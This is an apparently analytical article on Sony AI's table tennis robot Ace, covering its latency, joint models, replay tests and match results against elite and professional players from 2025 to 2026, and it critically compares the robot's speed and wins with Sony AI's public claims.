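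In the April 2025 matches, the racket reached a top speed of 19.8 m/s on a reset trajectory after a shot, but it never moved faster than 11.5 m/s when hitting the ball. Sony AI estimates that the rackets of the robot's human opponents exceeded 20 m/s at impact. It could not measure their speed precisely because they had no markers for the cameras to follow.

The arm could therefore swing almost twice as fast as it did when hitting the ball. It probably swung more slowly in part because the ball's flight between two shots often lasts less than a quarter of a second, and a full swing needs a long run-up. Accuracy is probably another reason, because a timing error puts the racket less far out of place in a slower swing. If the racket arrives 2 milliseconds early, it is 4 cm out of place at 20 m/s and 2.3 cm at 11.5 m/s. Most of the policy's reward came from getting the ball back on the table,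 so training probably favored slower swings, even though they also made its returns slower than its opponents'.

### Joints that a simulator can predict

A policy trained in simulation can compensate for a slow joint more easily than for an unpredictable one, because it can learn to start the movement earlier if the simulated joint is equally slow. Sony AI says the arm responds consistently to the policy's commands because it is stiff, vibrates little and has precise actuation.

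To model a joint, Sony AI's engineers move it, record its response and fit a simple equation to it. Torrente and colleagues call the result a second-order over-damped process model, which means that the joint approaches its commanded position without overshooting. With a delay, such a model has the form

$$T_1T_2\,\ddot q+(T_1+T_2)\,\dot q+q=u(t-\theta)$$

where *u* is the commanded position, *q* is the actual position, *θ* is the delay, and *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> describe how sluggish the joint is. When the command moves at a steady speed, the joint follows it *θ* + *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> later. If this adds up to 3 milliseconds in every joint, a racket moving at 11.5 m/s is 3.5 cm behind its command. Torrente and colleagues report lags of up to a few centimetres. Their serve planner therefore calculates where the racket will really be at contact, and chooses the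 commands to suit.

The engineers can leave the forces between joints out of the model partly because the gear ratios are high. An 80:1 gear reduces a disturbance of 8 newton metres at the joint to 0.1 newton metres at the motor. Stiff links also help, because a soft link would keep swinging after the motor had stopped, and a model of the joint alone would not include that movement.

The command rate also affects the model's accuracy. Sony AI's engineers fitted models of one joint at 500 and 1,000 commands a second and compared their predictions with the joint's measured position. The errors were substantially smaller at 1,000, the rate Ace uses. Both models were still accurate, with typical errors below about 0.0001 radians. For a racket one metre from the joint, that is 0.1 mm, far less than the 4 mm error that Mukai and colleagues allow for the whole robot.

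They chose 4 mm because the racket turns during a stroke. It can rotate at 20 rad/s while it hits the ball, so a point 4 mm from its centre moves up to 8 cm/s faster or slower than the centre. At 7 cm, near the edge of the blade, the difference can reach 1.4 m/s. A ball that hits off-centre therefore misses the policy's target speed, even if the racket's angle is perfect.

Some of the remaining variation shows up in serves, because the robot doesn't correct its movement during them. Torrente and colleagues had the robot repeat one toss 15 times with identical commands. After 0.7 seconds, the ball's position varied by about 1 cm in every direction, which they attribute to vibrations in the robot, small air currents and other random effects. That is twice the error the planner allows in the racket's position, so the toss can add more error than the stroke. Of the serves planned in simulation,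 54 per cent also worked on the real robot. Errors in the models of flight, bounce and racket contact also contribute to the failures.

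## Delay and measurement error: how large they are and what they cost

Ace's latency of 20.2 milliseconds is the sum of several delays. Sony AI's engineers list them for the version that played in April 2025. The last column shows how far a ball moving at a steady 20 m/s travels during each delay.

| Stage | Delay | Ball's travel at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the image | 8.0 ms | 16.0 cm |
| Finding the ball in the image | 1.9 ms | 3.8 cm |
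| Triangulation | 0.3 ms | 0.6 cm |
| Calculating the next movement | 5.0 ms | 10.0 cm |
| Sending the commands to the motors | 2.0 ms | 4.0 cm |
| Response of the motors | 3.0 ms | 6.0 cm |
| Total | 20.2 ms | 40.4 cm |

Half of the delay passes before the computer has located the ball. Capturing an image takes 8.0 ms, but a new image starts every 5 ms, so the cameras must begin each image before they finish delivering the previous one. The sensor needs about 4.4 ms per image even at its highest frame rate, and exposure and data transfer probably account for much of the rest.

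The 5.0 ms for calculating the movement is a time limit. The policy takes about 0.5 ms, the FAOC planner 0.01 ms, the reset trajectory up to 1 ms and the collision checks up to 1.5 ms, for a total of up to about 3 ms. The other 2 ms are a reserve for unusually long calculations. Finishing early doesn't make the robot faster, because the next movement always starts at a fixed time.

The total excludes spin estimation. Sony AI reports 1.4 ms for this step, and Hu and colleagues report 3 ms. It runs on a separate computer, so it doesn't delay the position measurements. Spin hardly changes in flight, so older estimates remain useful. Hu and colleagues' software averages up to 45 recent estimates, which cover 60 ms, and gives more weight to those with higher confidence.

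Once the ball hits a racket or the table, earlier spin estimates are useless. After an opponent's stroke, the network needs 15 ms of new events and 3 ms to process them, so the first spin estimate based entirely on the new flight arrives about 18 ms after contact. That is only slightly later than the first new position, which arrives after 10 to 15 ms, so including spin would barely change the total delay.

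### Delays that the software can correct

A program can calculate where the ball is now from an earlier position, the age of that position and the ball's velocity, so a delay doesn't have to make the racket miss. Ace's policy receives the time of each measurement and learned in training to allow for the measurement's age. Fifteen positions give the velocity to within about 0.04 m/s, so a delay of 20.2 ms adds less than 1 mm to the error in the ball's position.

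An unknown delay is much worse than a known one. If the software's estimate of a position's age is off by 1 ms, it misplaces a 20 m/s ball by 2 cm, several times the cameras' error of about 3 mm. Ace avoids this by running its cameras and motors from one clock. According to Mukai and colleagues, the devices on the motor network are synchronized to within a microsecond, and the pulse that triggers the cameras comes from the same network.

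The racket's delay is predictable too. When Mukai and colleagues tested full swings at up to 22 m/s, the racket lagged up to 12.8 cm behind its planned position. The gap grew roughly in proportion to the racket's speed, as it would with a constant delay. A gap of 12.8 cm at 22 m/s corresponds to a delay of 5.8 ms, close to the 5.0 ms in the table for sending the commands and moving the motors.

The simulated arm has the same delay. To check the simulated arm, Mukai and colleagues gave their joint models the commands from 62 seconds of strokes against a real player and compared the results with the motors' sensor readings. They estimated the average error at the racket as 0.56 mm in position and 0.0009 radians (0.05 degrees) in angle, below their limits of 4 mm and 0.003 radians.

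The model was less accurate than average for J3, the first of the three joints that swing the racket. Its error there reached 0.0087 radians, or half a degree. If the racket is 90 cm from J3's axis, an error that large moves the racket by 8 mm, twice the limit.

### When something unexpected happens

The 20.2 ms include only the time Ace spends processing a measurement and carrying out the result. If the ball clips the net and changes direction, Ace also has to wait for the next image, and then for its next decision. Images are 5 ms apart, so the first wait is 2.5 ms on average. Decisions are 32 ms apart, which adds another 16 ms on average. The time from the event to the start of the robot's response is therefore

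$$20.2 + 2.5 + 16 = 38.7\ \text{ms on average},\qquad 20.2 + 5 + 32 = 57.2\ \text{ms at worst}.$$

A ball at 20 m/s travels 77 cm in the average case and 1.14 m in the worst.

The first response may also be a poor one, because a single new position can show that the ball isn't where it was expected to be, but not where it is going. Waiting for five positions takes another 20 ms and brings the average delay to 59 ms. The joints then need 32 ms to reach their new targets, so a correction based on five positions takes about 90 ms.

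The same delays apply after every stroke by the opponent. The policy's inputs describe only the ball, the robot and the requested shot, so it can't react to the opponent's shot until the ball has left their racket.

For the 2026 matches, Sony AI reduced the latency of ball detection from about 10 ms to 8.5 ms. These figures must include taking the image and triangulation, because finding the ball in the image took only 1.9 ms even before the reduction. Hu and colleagues give 7.5 ms for positions from the nine cameras, perhaps because they counted from a different moment. A ball moving at 20 m/s travels 3 cm in the 1.5 ms saved. If nothing else changed, the reduction shortened the average response to an unexpected event from 39 to 37 ms. Stronger motors and the new reward for getting into position early therefore probably contributed more to Ace's quicker movement against professionals than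 the lower latency did.

### Is Ace really ten times faster than a person?

Sony AI compares Ace's delay of 20.2 ms with roughly 230 ms (232 ms exactly) for elite players. By this comparison, Ace is more than eleven times as fast. In 232 ms, a ball at 20 m/s would travel 4.6 m, about 1.7 times the length of the table.

The human figure comes from a laboratory test of 37 young table tennis players from 23 countries, reported in *The Speed of Neural Visual Motion Perception and Processing* (Hülsdünker, Ostermann and Mierau, 2019). Each player watched a pattern on a screen and pressed a button as fast as they could when it began to expand or contract. The pauses between movements varied randomly from 2 to 6 seconds so that players could not anticipate the next one. Their average reaction time was 232 ms for a fast-moving pattern and 258 ms for a slow one.

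These players were on average 13.5 years old and had trained for seven years. They were among the best of their age, but Sony AI defines an elite player as someone with at least ten years of serious training. Hülsdünker and colleagues point out that reaction times keep improving until about the age of 20, so adult players may well be faster. The pattern also had a contrast of only 10 per cent, and low contrast slows visual processing. A white ball on a brightly lit court should be easier to see.

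The 232 ms also include the time it took to press the button. Electrodes on the forearm detected the first muscle activity after 181 ms, and the finger took another 51 ms to complete the press. Ace's 20.2 ms delay ends when its motors respond to a command, before the racket has moved any significant distance, so it is better compared with the 181 ms.

People are even faster at correcting a movement they have already begun. In *Intercepting moving targets*, Brenner, Bom and Smeets (2026) asked 22 people to hit a disk moving across a large screen. As the finger started to move, the disk jumped 1 cm to the left or right. The finger began to change course 114 ms after the jump, whether participants slid it across the screen or lifted it and tapped. By the time the finger reached the disk, about a quarter of a second after the jump, participants had corrected for almost the whole centimetre on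 average.

Moving a finger towards a moving disk is more like adjusting a swing than pressing a button is, and the participants weren't selected for skill at any sport. But it is easier than changing the angle and speed of a racket, and the disk moved at only 0.6 m/s.

| Delay | Time | Ball's travel at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ace, processing and motor response only | 20 ms | 0.4 m |
| Ace, unexpected event, average | 39 ms | 0.8 m |
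| Ace, unexpected event, worst case | 57 ms | 1.1 m |
| Person correcting a finger movement | 114 ms | 2.3 m |
| Young player, first muscle activity | 181 ms | 3.6 m |
| Young player, button pressed | 232 ms | 4.6 m |

The human times are measured from the event itself, so the fair comparison is with Ace's 39 ms. On that basis, Ace is three to five times as fast as a person, depending on the task, which is a large advantage but much smaller than Sony AI's figures suggest.

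### Players who move before the ball does

Laboratory reaction times can't fully explain how people return the fastest shots. The ball's flight between shots often lasts less than 0.25 seconds, so a player who began to move 232 ms after the opponent's stroke would have less than 18 ms left to reach the ball. Players have to start earlier to return these shots. Most shots leave more time. In a 1991 study of top players that Mukai and colleagues cite, the average time from the opponent's hit to the player's own was 0.66 seconds, which would leave more than 0.4 seconds after a 232 ms reaction.

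According to *Blink Behaviour, Pupil Diameter, and Technical Performance* (2026), table tennis players use the opponent's movement, the contact between racket and ball, and the first part of the ball's flight to judge a shot, and experts have to anticipate it before all of this information is available.

The clearest evidence comes from tennis. Jalali, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Information Accrual From the Period Preceding Racket-Ball Contact for Tennis Ground Strokes*, describe experiments in which viewers watched a video that stopped when the racket met the ball. They could still tell the direction of the shot more often than chance. *The role of proximal body information on anticipatory judgment in tennis* (2017) reports that skilled players can predict the direction even before contact, and do so better than novices.

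Expert table tennis players don't watch the ball all the way. In *Visual Strategies for Eye and Head Movements During Table Tennis Rallies* (2022), experts watched it for less time than slightly weaker players, and players looked away earlier in faster rallies. A person who continually corrected the stroke to match the latest view of the ball would keep watching it.

A player with a reaction time of 181 ms who correctly reads a shot 150 ms before the opponent hits it can respond 31 ms after contact, slightly less than Ace's average delay. The 150 ms figure is illustrative, and a prediction from body movement can be wrong, especially if the opponent disguises the shot. Ace's advantage is therefore greatest when anticipation fails, for example when the ball clips the net or the opponent changes the stroke at the last moment.

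### Replaying real shots to altered versions of Ace

To find which features of Ace mattered, Sony AI's engineers changed one at a time, retrained the policy, and replayed 139 serves and 484 strokes by human players from the April 2025 matches. The policy received the original sensor readings, including their errors and gaps, while a simulator calculated how the robot would have moved. Once the simulated racket hit the ball, or the recording ended because the real robot had hit it, the simulator also calculated the ball's movement. For each setting, the engineers trained three policies from different random seeds and compared the share of balls they returned.

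| Change | Effect on the share of balls returned |
|---|---|
| Sensors at half or a quarter of the normal rate | Lower, and lowest at a quarter |
| No spin measurements | Much lower, but still over 65% |
| Training without sensor noise | Lower on average |
| Training with two or four times the normal noise | Gradually lower |
| Training with two or four times the real sensor delay | Lower, with larger differences between policies |
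| Training without random changes to the bounce | Slightly lower |
| Twice as many decisions a second | Lower |
| Half or a quarter as many decisions a second | Lower |

Slower sensors make Ace wait longer for each image and estimate the ball's velocity less accurately. At 50 images a second, the average wait for the next image is 10 ms instead of 2.5 ms. In the first 40 ms of a flight, Ace would get three positions instead of nine. With an error of 3 mm in each position, the velocity error of a straight-line fit rises from 0.08 to 0.11 m/s. The test doesn't show whether the longer wait or the less accurate velocity matters more.

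Without spin measurements, Ace returned only about 65 per cent of shots, which would be a serious handicap in a rally. A robot with that return rate has a 27 per cent chance of returning three shots in a row, compared with 42 per cent for one that returns 75 per cent. A real opponent would lower the return rate further. Conti and colleagues observe that skilled players look for the shots a robot can't handle, so they would soon use more spin against a robot that couldn't measure it than the recorded players used against an Ace that could.

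The tests of noise and delay changed only the training. The replayed recordings always had the noise and delay of the real sensors, so the tests show that the simulator has to match those sensors. A policy trained without noise probably relies too heavily on each reading, and one trained with too long a delay acts as if the ball were further along than it is. Neither test shows how much Ace would gain from better cameras, or how many balls it would miss if its sensors were slower and its policy had been trained for that.

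The replay test by Bi and colleagues comes closer to showing the effect of delay, because a slower robot would have to predict further ahead. The test included serves and shots by university players as well as the professionals' shots. The table gives the results with the neural network's predictions.

| Recorded shots | Hit, 120 ms ahead | Hit, 175 ms ahead | Returned, 120 ms ahead | Returned, 175 ms ahead |
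|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 by professionals | 170 | 164 | 117 | 92 |
| 200 by university players | 195 | 187 | 146 | 125 |
| 100 serves | 98 | 97 | 76 | 68 |

Predicting the ball 55 ms further ahead hardly changed how many balls the racket reached, but it reduced returns by 10 to 21 per cent. The racket can still hit the ball if its predicted position is slightly wrong, but an error in its predicted speed or spin can send the return off the table. With predictions from a less accurate physics model, however, returns of university players' shots rose from 80 to 86. The two policies were also trained separately, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

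The result for decision frequency is surprising, because deciding every 16 ms instead of every 32 would cut the average wait for a decision from 16 to 8 ms, more than five times the saving from faster ball detection. Ace already makes seven or eight decisions during a flight of 0.25 seconds. Sony AI's engineers think doubling that number makes training harder, because the policy has to learn which of a longer series of actions led to success and needs better ways of trying out new movements. A different training method might make faster decisions worthwhile.

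All of these tests simulate the arm and the contact between racket and ball. If the simulated racket sends a ball onto the table but the real one would send it long, the test counts a return that Ace wouldn't have made. The tests also count a weak return the same as a winning shot, and the opponent never replies. Each setting was tested with only three policies, so small differences, such as the one for the random bounces, may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the large drop without spin measurements.

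### Errors at the racket

The simulated contact between ball and racket is a particular weakness, because Ace's predictions are least accurate there. Conti and colleagues took the last measurement before a ball hit Ace's racket, calculated the contact and the flight that followed, and compared the predicted landing point with the real one. The median error was 15 cm, and a quarter of the predictions were off by more than about 25 cm. The standard physics model had a median error of 37 cm. Ace can therefore aim for a part of the table, but it can't reliably hit a spot near the edge.

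Flight causes little of this error, since the calculated paths were generally within 2 cm of the measured ones. Most of it comes from the contact between ball and racket. Balls often hit the racket away from its centre, where the rubber behaves differently. The software's estimate of where the racket is is also inexact, because the motors' sensors can't detect bending in the arm or small errors in its manufacture and calibration. Conti and colleagues estimate that these can cause errors of about 8 mm in the racket's position, 0.2 m/s in its velocity and 0.7 degrees in its angle. Mukai and colleagues' average error of 0.56 mm doesn't include these errors, because they compared their models with readings from the same sensors.

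An error of 0.7 degrees in the racket's angle is four times Mukai and colleagues' limit, so by their calculation it would shift the ball's landing point by about 40 cm instead of 10 cm. Measuring the racket directly, for example with cameras, might therefore improve Ace's aim more than measuring the ball more precisely. Conti and colleagues propose adding such a measurement to the simulator.

### The smashes that flew too far

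The policy learned in a simulator that overestimated the drag on fast balls. According to Dürr's account for Sony AI, Ace's hardest smashes landed on the table in simulation but flew too far in reality.

The size of the effect depends on how wrong the drag coefficient was, which Dürr didn't say. Suppose the simulator used 0.55, the value that fits slow balls, when the correct value for a fast ball without spin was 0.47. A smash leaves the racket at 17.5 m/s, 30 cm above one end of the table and heading 3.3 degrees downwards. It would land 10 cm inside the far end line in the simulator and about 4 cm further on in reality, still on the table. If the ball left the racket 0.7 degrees higher, it would land 18 cm further on and miss the table.

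In this example, the drag error alone causes a miss only when a smash is aimed at the last few centimetres of the table. Conti and colleagues also note that fast shots are too brief for small drag errors to build up. Smashes that missed by much more were probably also affected by errors in the racket contact. But the drag error always acts in the same direction, so a policy that learns to hit hard and deep in the simulator will repeatedly send its best smashes long.

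It also affects incoming smashes. In the same example, the real ball would reach the far end of the table 6 ms earlier and about 6 per cent faster than predicted. Ace can correct much of this error as new measurements arrive, which it can't do for a ball it has already hit.

Conti and colleagues' new coefficients reduced the median error in the calculated flight path from 9.7 mm with the *Nature* article's model to 8.1 mm. The gain was larger for difficult shots. The 75th-percentile error fell by 28 per cent.

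## Match results and shot measurements

In the April 2025 matches described in *Nature*, Ace beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals it faced. By April 2026 it was winning most of its matches against professionals, although it did much better against women than against men.

### April 2025: five elite players and two professionals

Two umpires from the Japanese Table Tennis Association judged the games, according to Fortune. The elite players, three women and two men, had 10 to 15 years of experience, and their best results came mostly from high-school and university competitions. They trained about 20 hours a week on average, though one trained only 10. The professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, play in the Japanese professional league, according to Nature Asia. In 2019, Ando reached 29th in the women's world ranking and Sone 205th in the men's.

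A match is the best of an odd number of games, and a game normally goes to 11 points. Ace played 13 games against the elite players, never more than three per match. It played four games against Ando and three against Sone, so these two matches must have been the best of five. Ace won only one game against a professional, so it lost 3–1 to Ando and 3–0 to Sone. (In June 2026, Sony AI wrote that Ace won its "first game" against a professional in December 2025, but it probably meant its first match.)

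Ace won three of its five matches, which shows that it could beat players of this standard, but five matches are too few to show how often. A robot that wins one match in five over the long run has a 6 per cent chance of winning at least three out of five, and one that wins nine in ten has an 8 per cent chance of winning three or fewer.

All seven opponents were right-handed. Ace should cope with left-handers because it trained on mirrored shots, but these matches didn't test that.

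Sony AI's engineers also changed how Ace chose its shots between games. In some games a single policy played every shot, and in others a program chose among several policies at random, by rules based on the incoming spin, or with a model that predicted the chance of winning the point. In two games the engineers switched methods partway through, and they believe this made Ace play worse. The results therefore cover several methods, each used in only a few games.

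### December 2025: the first win over a professional

According to Sony AI's press release, Ace played four people in December 2025 and beat both elite players and one of the two professionals. The release includes no scores. The professional who lost was Mayuka Taira, according to Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read*. Kazuhiro Yoshimura presumably beat Ace, since he is the only other professional on Sony AI's project page who first played it that month.

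Some of the people who played Ace in December had faced it before, although the release calls all four opponents new. The project page lists four newcomers and two returning elite players, Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony’s AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players* also has a photograph from a December match against Yamato Kawamata, a coach who had been playing Ace since late 2023.

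The release's count may include only the newcomers. If so, it omits the results against at least three people who already knew the robot, which could show whether people play better against Ace once they are used to it.

### February to April 2026: eight professionals

Sony AI published every score from the 2026 matches. Each match was the best of three games, and most players had several matches on the same day. In the table, Ace's points come first, and "won" or "lost" refers to Ace.

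| Date | Opponent and best world ranking | External umpires | Matches Ace won | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao (women's 195th) | No | 3 of 3 | won 11–4, 11–7; won 11–9, 11–8; won 11–5, 11–8 |
| 26 February | Shiomi (women's 32nd) | No | 3 of 4 | won 11–6, 11–4; lost 11–9, 10–11, 7–11; won 11–7, 11–8; won 11–5, 9–11, 11–0 |
| 4 March | Ono (men's 296th) | No | 0 of 3 | lost 9–11, 7–11; lost 7–11, 5–11; lost 6–11, 5–11 |
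| 18 March | Shiomi again | No | 2 of 2 | won 11–10, 11–7; won 11–3, 11–3 |
| 18 March | Okano (men's 179th) | No | 2 of 2 | won 11–5, 11–5; won 11–0, 11–3 |
| 25 March | Miyuu Kihara (women's 13th) | Yes | 3 of 3 | won 11–1, 11–3; won 11–6, 11–2; won 11–6, 6–11, 11–5 |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki (men's 99th) | Yes | 1 of 3 | won 11–3, 11–2; lost 9–11, 7–11; lost 11–5, 7–11, 9–11 |
| 25 March | Igarashi (men's 211th) | Yes | 1 of 2 | lost 11–8, 5–11, 10–11; won 11–10, 11–5 |
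| 21 April | Miu Hirano (women's 5th) | Yes | 2 of 2 | won 11–6, 11–3; won 11–3, 11–7 |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches and 59 per cent of the points. It lost matches to Shiomi, Ono, Ryuzaki and Igarashi, and Ono was the only opponent it never beat.

Sony AI says in its text that licensed umpires officiated all the matches, but notes under its table that the matches against Nagao, Shiomi, Ono and Okano were internal assessments without external umpires. Ace won 10 of the 14 internal matches and 7 of the 10 with external umpires, or about 70 per cent of each. These similar win rates give no sign that internal umpiring favoured the robot, although the opponents were different.

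Four games ended 11–10, a score the international rules don't allow because play continues from 10–10 until one player leads by two points. According to Nature Asia, the 2025 matches followed the rules of the Japanese professional league, in which a single point decides a game tied at 10–10, and the 2026 matches probably did too. Igarashi won his match against Ace on such a point.

Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women but only 4 of 10 against men. It still won 52 per cent of the points against the men, so many of those matches were close. World ranking was a poor guide to the results. Okano, 193rd in the men's ranking in April 2026, won only 13 points in four games, while Ono, who was 357th, won all six of his. Some players' styles may work better against the robot, but with only four men it is hard to say more.

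Hirano guessed that Ace could reach the top ten among women and about 50th place among men. Her guess about the women is plausible but untested, because Ace has not played anyone who was in the top 25 at the time. Kihara, the highest-ranked player it has beaten, was 26th. The results against men don't support 50th place, since none of the four men it played had ever ranked higher than 99th and Ace lost most of its matches against them. Some of these men may be better than their rankings, which count international events but not matches in the Japanese league.

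Sony AI often counts the opponents Ace has beaten at least once, which makes the robot look stronger than its share of matches won does. For example, Sony AI's *Advancing AI* (2026) mentions wins over seven ranked professionals. Three of the seven (Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki) no longer had a world ranking in April 2026. The April press release says that Ace beat three new professionals (Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi) at least once each in March. Ace won five of its eight matches against them. Beating an opponent at least once is easier with several attempts. A robot with a 40 per cent chance of winning each match would win at least one of three 78 per cent of the time.

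Sony AI also describes Ace as "consistently outperforming professional players", which is fair for its results against women but not against men.

Sony AI doesn't seem to have published any newer results. In late November 2026, the June match report was still the latest in its *News & Blog Archive*.

### Serves and returns

A server wins a direct serve point when the opponent fails to return the serve. In April 2025, Ace won 16 of these against the elite players, who together won 8. The two sides serve about equally often, so the comparison is fair, but the numbers are small. If both sides were equally likely to win such points, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15 per cent of the time.

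Ace's serves averaged 6.9 m/s and 200 rad/s, slightly below the elite players' averages of 7.3 m/s and 214 rad/s. Serves that won points directly were spread over the whole range of speeds and spins for both Ace and the human players, so Ace didn't rely on especially fast or heavily spinning serves to win these points.

Varying its serves may have helped Ace. Against the elite players, it had 15 prepared serves, and a program chose one that it had not used recently and that had a different type of spin from the last serves. Against the professionals, Ace had 13 serves. Experts had received each one repeatedly and rated its difficulty from 1 to 100, and Ace used only those rated above 50. It chose among them at random, favoring the higher-rated ones, and adjusted the ratings after each point.

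Ace won four direct points in seven games with the second method and 16 in 13 games with the first. The professionals were better at returning serves, so Sony AI's engineers don't conclude that the first method is better.

Ace returned more than 75 per cent of shots at spins up to 450 rad/s (72 revolutions per second), according to the press release. This range includes most serves, since even the professionals' serves averaged only 230 rad/s. It doesn't include the hardest topspin shots, which reached almost twice the 450 rad/s limit. The release gives no return rate for the human players, so we can't tell from this figure whether Ace was more reliable.

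### Ball speed and spin

The table gives the highest values that Ace's cameras measured in April 2025, just after the ball left the racket. "Return" means any stroke after the serve.

| Highest value | Ace | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a serve | 9.1 m/s | 10.1 m/s |
| Speed of a return | 16.4 m/s | 25.9 m/s |
| Total spin on a serve | 376 rad/s | 740 rad/s |
| Total spin on a return | 600 rad/s | 867 rad/s |
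| Topspin on a return | 596 rad/s | 854 rad/s |
| Backspin on a return | 486 rad/s | 366 rad/s |
| Sidespin on a return | 464 rad/s | 484 rad/s |

The fastest human return was 58 per cent faster than Ace's fastest. The human players' rackets were also moving much faster at impact. Ace produced more backspin on returns than anyone it played, and almost as much sidespin. Nature Asia says that Ace won points with varied spin rather than simply with faster shots, which is plausible given these measurements.

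Each value in the table comes from a single ball, so one unusual shot or measurement error could change it. Averages would better describe ordinary play.

Sony AI says on its project page that Ace can "return balls at linear velocities of up to 19.6m/s". This is probably the speed of the fastest incoming ball that Ace returned, because Ace's own fastest shot in the April 2025 matches was 16.4 m/s. If Sony AI measured the incoming ball as it left the opponent's racket, Ace failed to return the fastest human shots. But a ball hit at 25.9 m/s slows to 19.6 m/s after about 2 m of flight, so if Sony AI measured the speed later, Ace may have returned those shots too.

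Sony AI published a graph comparing the speed and spin of shots in the 2025 and 2026 matches. After an upgrade that included stronger motors, Ace's shots were faster and had more spin in 2026. They were about as fast as the professionals' shots, but Ace still couldn't match the professionals' highest spins. The human players' shots were about equally fast in both years, but the 2026 professionals put much more spin on the ball than the 2025 opponents had.

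Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, told Sony AI in April 2026 that people used to hit harder and with more spin than the robot, but it had since caught up. The later graph supports him on speed but not on spin, at least in comparison with professionals. Sony AI suggests that Ace could beat stronger players if it produced more spin. The comparison makes this a reasonable guess but doesn't show how many points Ace lost because it lacked spin.

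### New opponents and a changing robot

Most opponents had never played Ace before, including, according to Sony AI, all eight professionals in 2026, although Shiomi returned for a second session three weeks after her first. Ace had trained on shots from the 2025 matches and from internal tests against other professionals. It therefore started with much more experience of strong human play than its opponents had of playing a robot.

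Ryuzaki may have learned quickly. If Sony AI's table lists the matches in the order they were played, he won 5 of 27 points in his first match, then 49 of 92 in the next two, both of which he won. In six of the nine sessions, Ace's opponent won a larger share of the points after the first match, which is weak evidence that people improve against Ace within a day. In the other three, Okano, Igarashi and Shiomi (in her second session) did worse after the first match.

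A series of matches against the same people over several months would be a better test, if the robot stayed the same. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation of Ace's performance, told Sony AI that new opponents sometimes reveal flaws nobody had noticed. He added that a player's warm-up, tiredness and confidence also affect the result, so results can vary even against the same opponent.

Ace changed a great deal between April 2025 and 2026, so the combined results would not give a win rate for any one version of the robot. Sony AI doesn't say whether it changed Ace between February and April 2026. Shiomi won one match of four in February and none of two in March. The robot may have improved, but with so few matches the difference could easily be chance.

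The matches against professionals were also shorter in 2026, when they were best of three games, than in 2025, when they were best of five. The shorter format makes upsets only slightly more likely, since a player who wins 60 per cent of games would lose 35 per cent of best-of-three matches and 32 per cent of best-of-five matches. But it also gives a person less time to find the robot's weaknesses.

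Sony AI arranged the matches and measured the shots with its own cameras. The external umpires make the scores of the matches they officiated credible, but they didn't check the speeds, spins or return rates. Ace won seven of the 10 umpired matches in 2026, which would be compatible with a long-run win rate of about 40 to 90 per cent if each match were an independent trial with the same odds. The real uncertainty is larger, because those matches involved only four opponents.

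## Which advantages came from a non-human body and senses

In April 2025, Ace's fastest return was more than a third slower than the fastest human return, so it must have won its points in other ways. Dürr told Dunham that Ace is superhuman at reading spin and at reacting. He added that it surprises people because it learned in simulation rather than by watching them play. The players who lost to it talked more about its lack of emotion.

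The evidence of an advantage is strongest for the spin measurements, because Sony AI tested the robot without them. The evidence for the other advantages comes mainly from players' accounts and comparisons with other robots.

### Views from around the court

Ace can see the ball from nine directions, which no player can do. A person's eyes are about 6.5 cm apart, so their lines of sight to a ball 3 m away meet at an angle of only 1.2 degrees. The formula for two views then gives an error in the ball's distance 65 times as large as for two cameras whose lines of sight meet at a right angle. With a sideways error of 1 mm in each view, the distance would be off by 6.5 cm. People also judge distance in other ways, such as by how quickly the ball seems to grow, so their real disadvantage is smaller.

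The University of Hong Kong's team designed its humanoid robot to rely on onboard cameras, according to Zhang (2026) in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*. For a competition in August 2026, the team also connected it to motion-capture cameras around the table, which can measure the ball's position and spin more precisely. This suggests that outside views help, but Zhang doesn't compare the robot's results with and without them.

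Sony AI doesn't seem to have published such a test either. Its engineers tried slower sensors in their replay tests, but not fewer cameras. They could replay the recorded shots with positions calculated from only two cameras at Ace's end of the table, if they kept the data from each camera.

### Spin read from the ball

People judge spin mostly from the movement of the opponent's racket, so a skilled player can mislead them by making different strokes look alike. Ace measures the spin of each shot from the ball itself, as the *Approximate Python Code* shows, so a disguised stroke can't mislead it. In the replay tests, policies without spin measurements returned far fewer balls, which makes measuring spin the best-supported of Ace's advantages.

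This advantage helps less against a ball with hardly any spin. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both won and lost against Ace, told Sony AI that Ace returned serves with complex spin by putting complex spin on the ball. When Takenaka hit a knuckle serve, which has almost no spin, Ace's return was simpler and Takenaka could attack it. Dunham reports that Takenaka considered this the main reason for winning.

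There are two plausible explanations for the simpler returns. A racket can use some of an incoming ball's spin, but if the ball has none, the stroke has to produce all the spin on the return, and Ace produced less spin than the best human players. The software could also be the cause. In five of the 13 games against elite players in April 2025, a program chose among several policies according to whether the ball had topspin, backspin or less than 50 rad/s of either. A rule like this could make the robot return plain serves in a recognizable way. Takenaka didn't say which version of Ace used the simpler returns.

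Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, writes that professionals exploited Ace's limited reach and speed, and its difficulty with extreme or highly deceptive shots. The measurements support the claims about reach and speed. The claim about deception is harder to reconcile with how Ace works, because its policy receives no data on the opponent's stroke. Walia may mean shots with unusual spin, or shots that arrive where Ace is badly placed to hit them.

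### What Ace doesn't see

Walia also says that the nine cameras track the opponent and the racket. The cameras did provide some data on the racket, but the policy that played the rallies never received it. Only one of Ace's methods for choosing shots is known to have used it. That method used a model trained on data from elite players. The model took the state of the ball and the opponent's racket before the shot, and predicted the chance of winning the point for each combination of landing position and spin that Ace could request.

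Sony AI's engineers used this method in only three games, all against professionals, and in one of them for only part of the game. Ace won only one game against professionals in April 2025, so it won at most one of these three. Because the engineers did not use the method against elite players, watching the opponent did not contribute to Ace's wins over them.

Ace ignores the opponent's body, which is a disadvantage because a person can start moving before the ball is hit and Ace can't. This limitation comes from Ace's design and doesn't apply to all robots. *LATTE-MV* (Etaat, 2025) uses ordinary single-camera videos of players to teach a robot to anticipate hits. That robot is a seven-joint arm on a base that moves in two directions, so its body is broadly similar to Ace's.

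### Short delay

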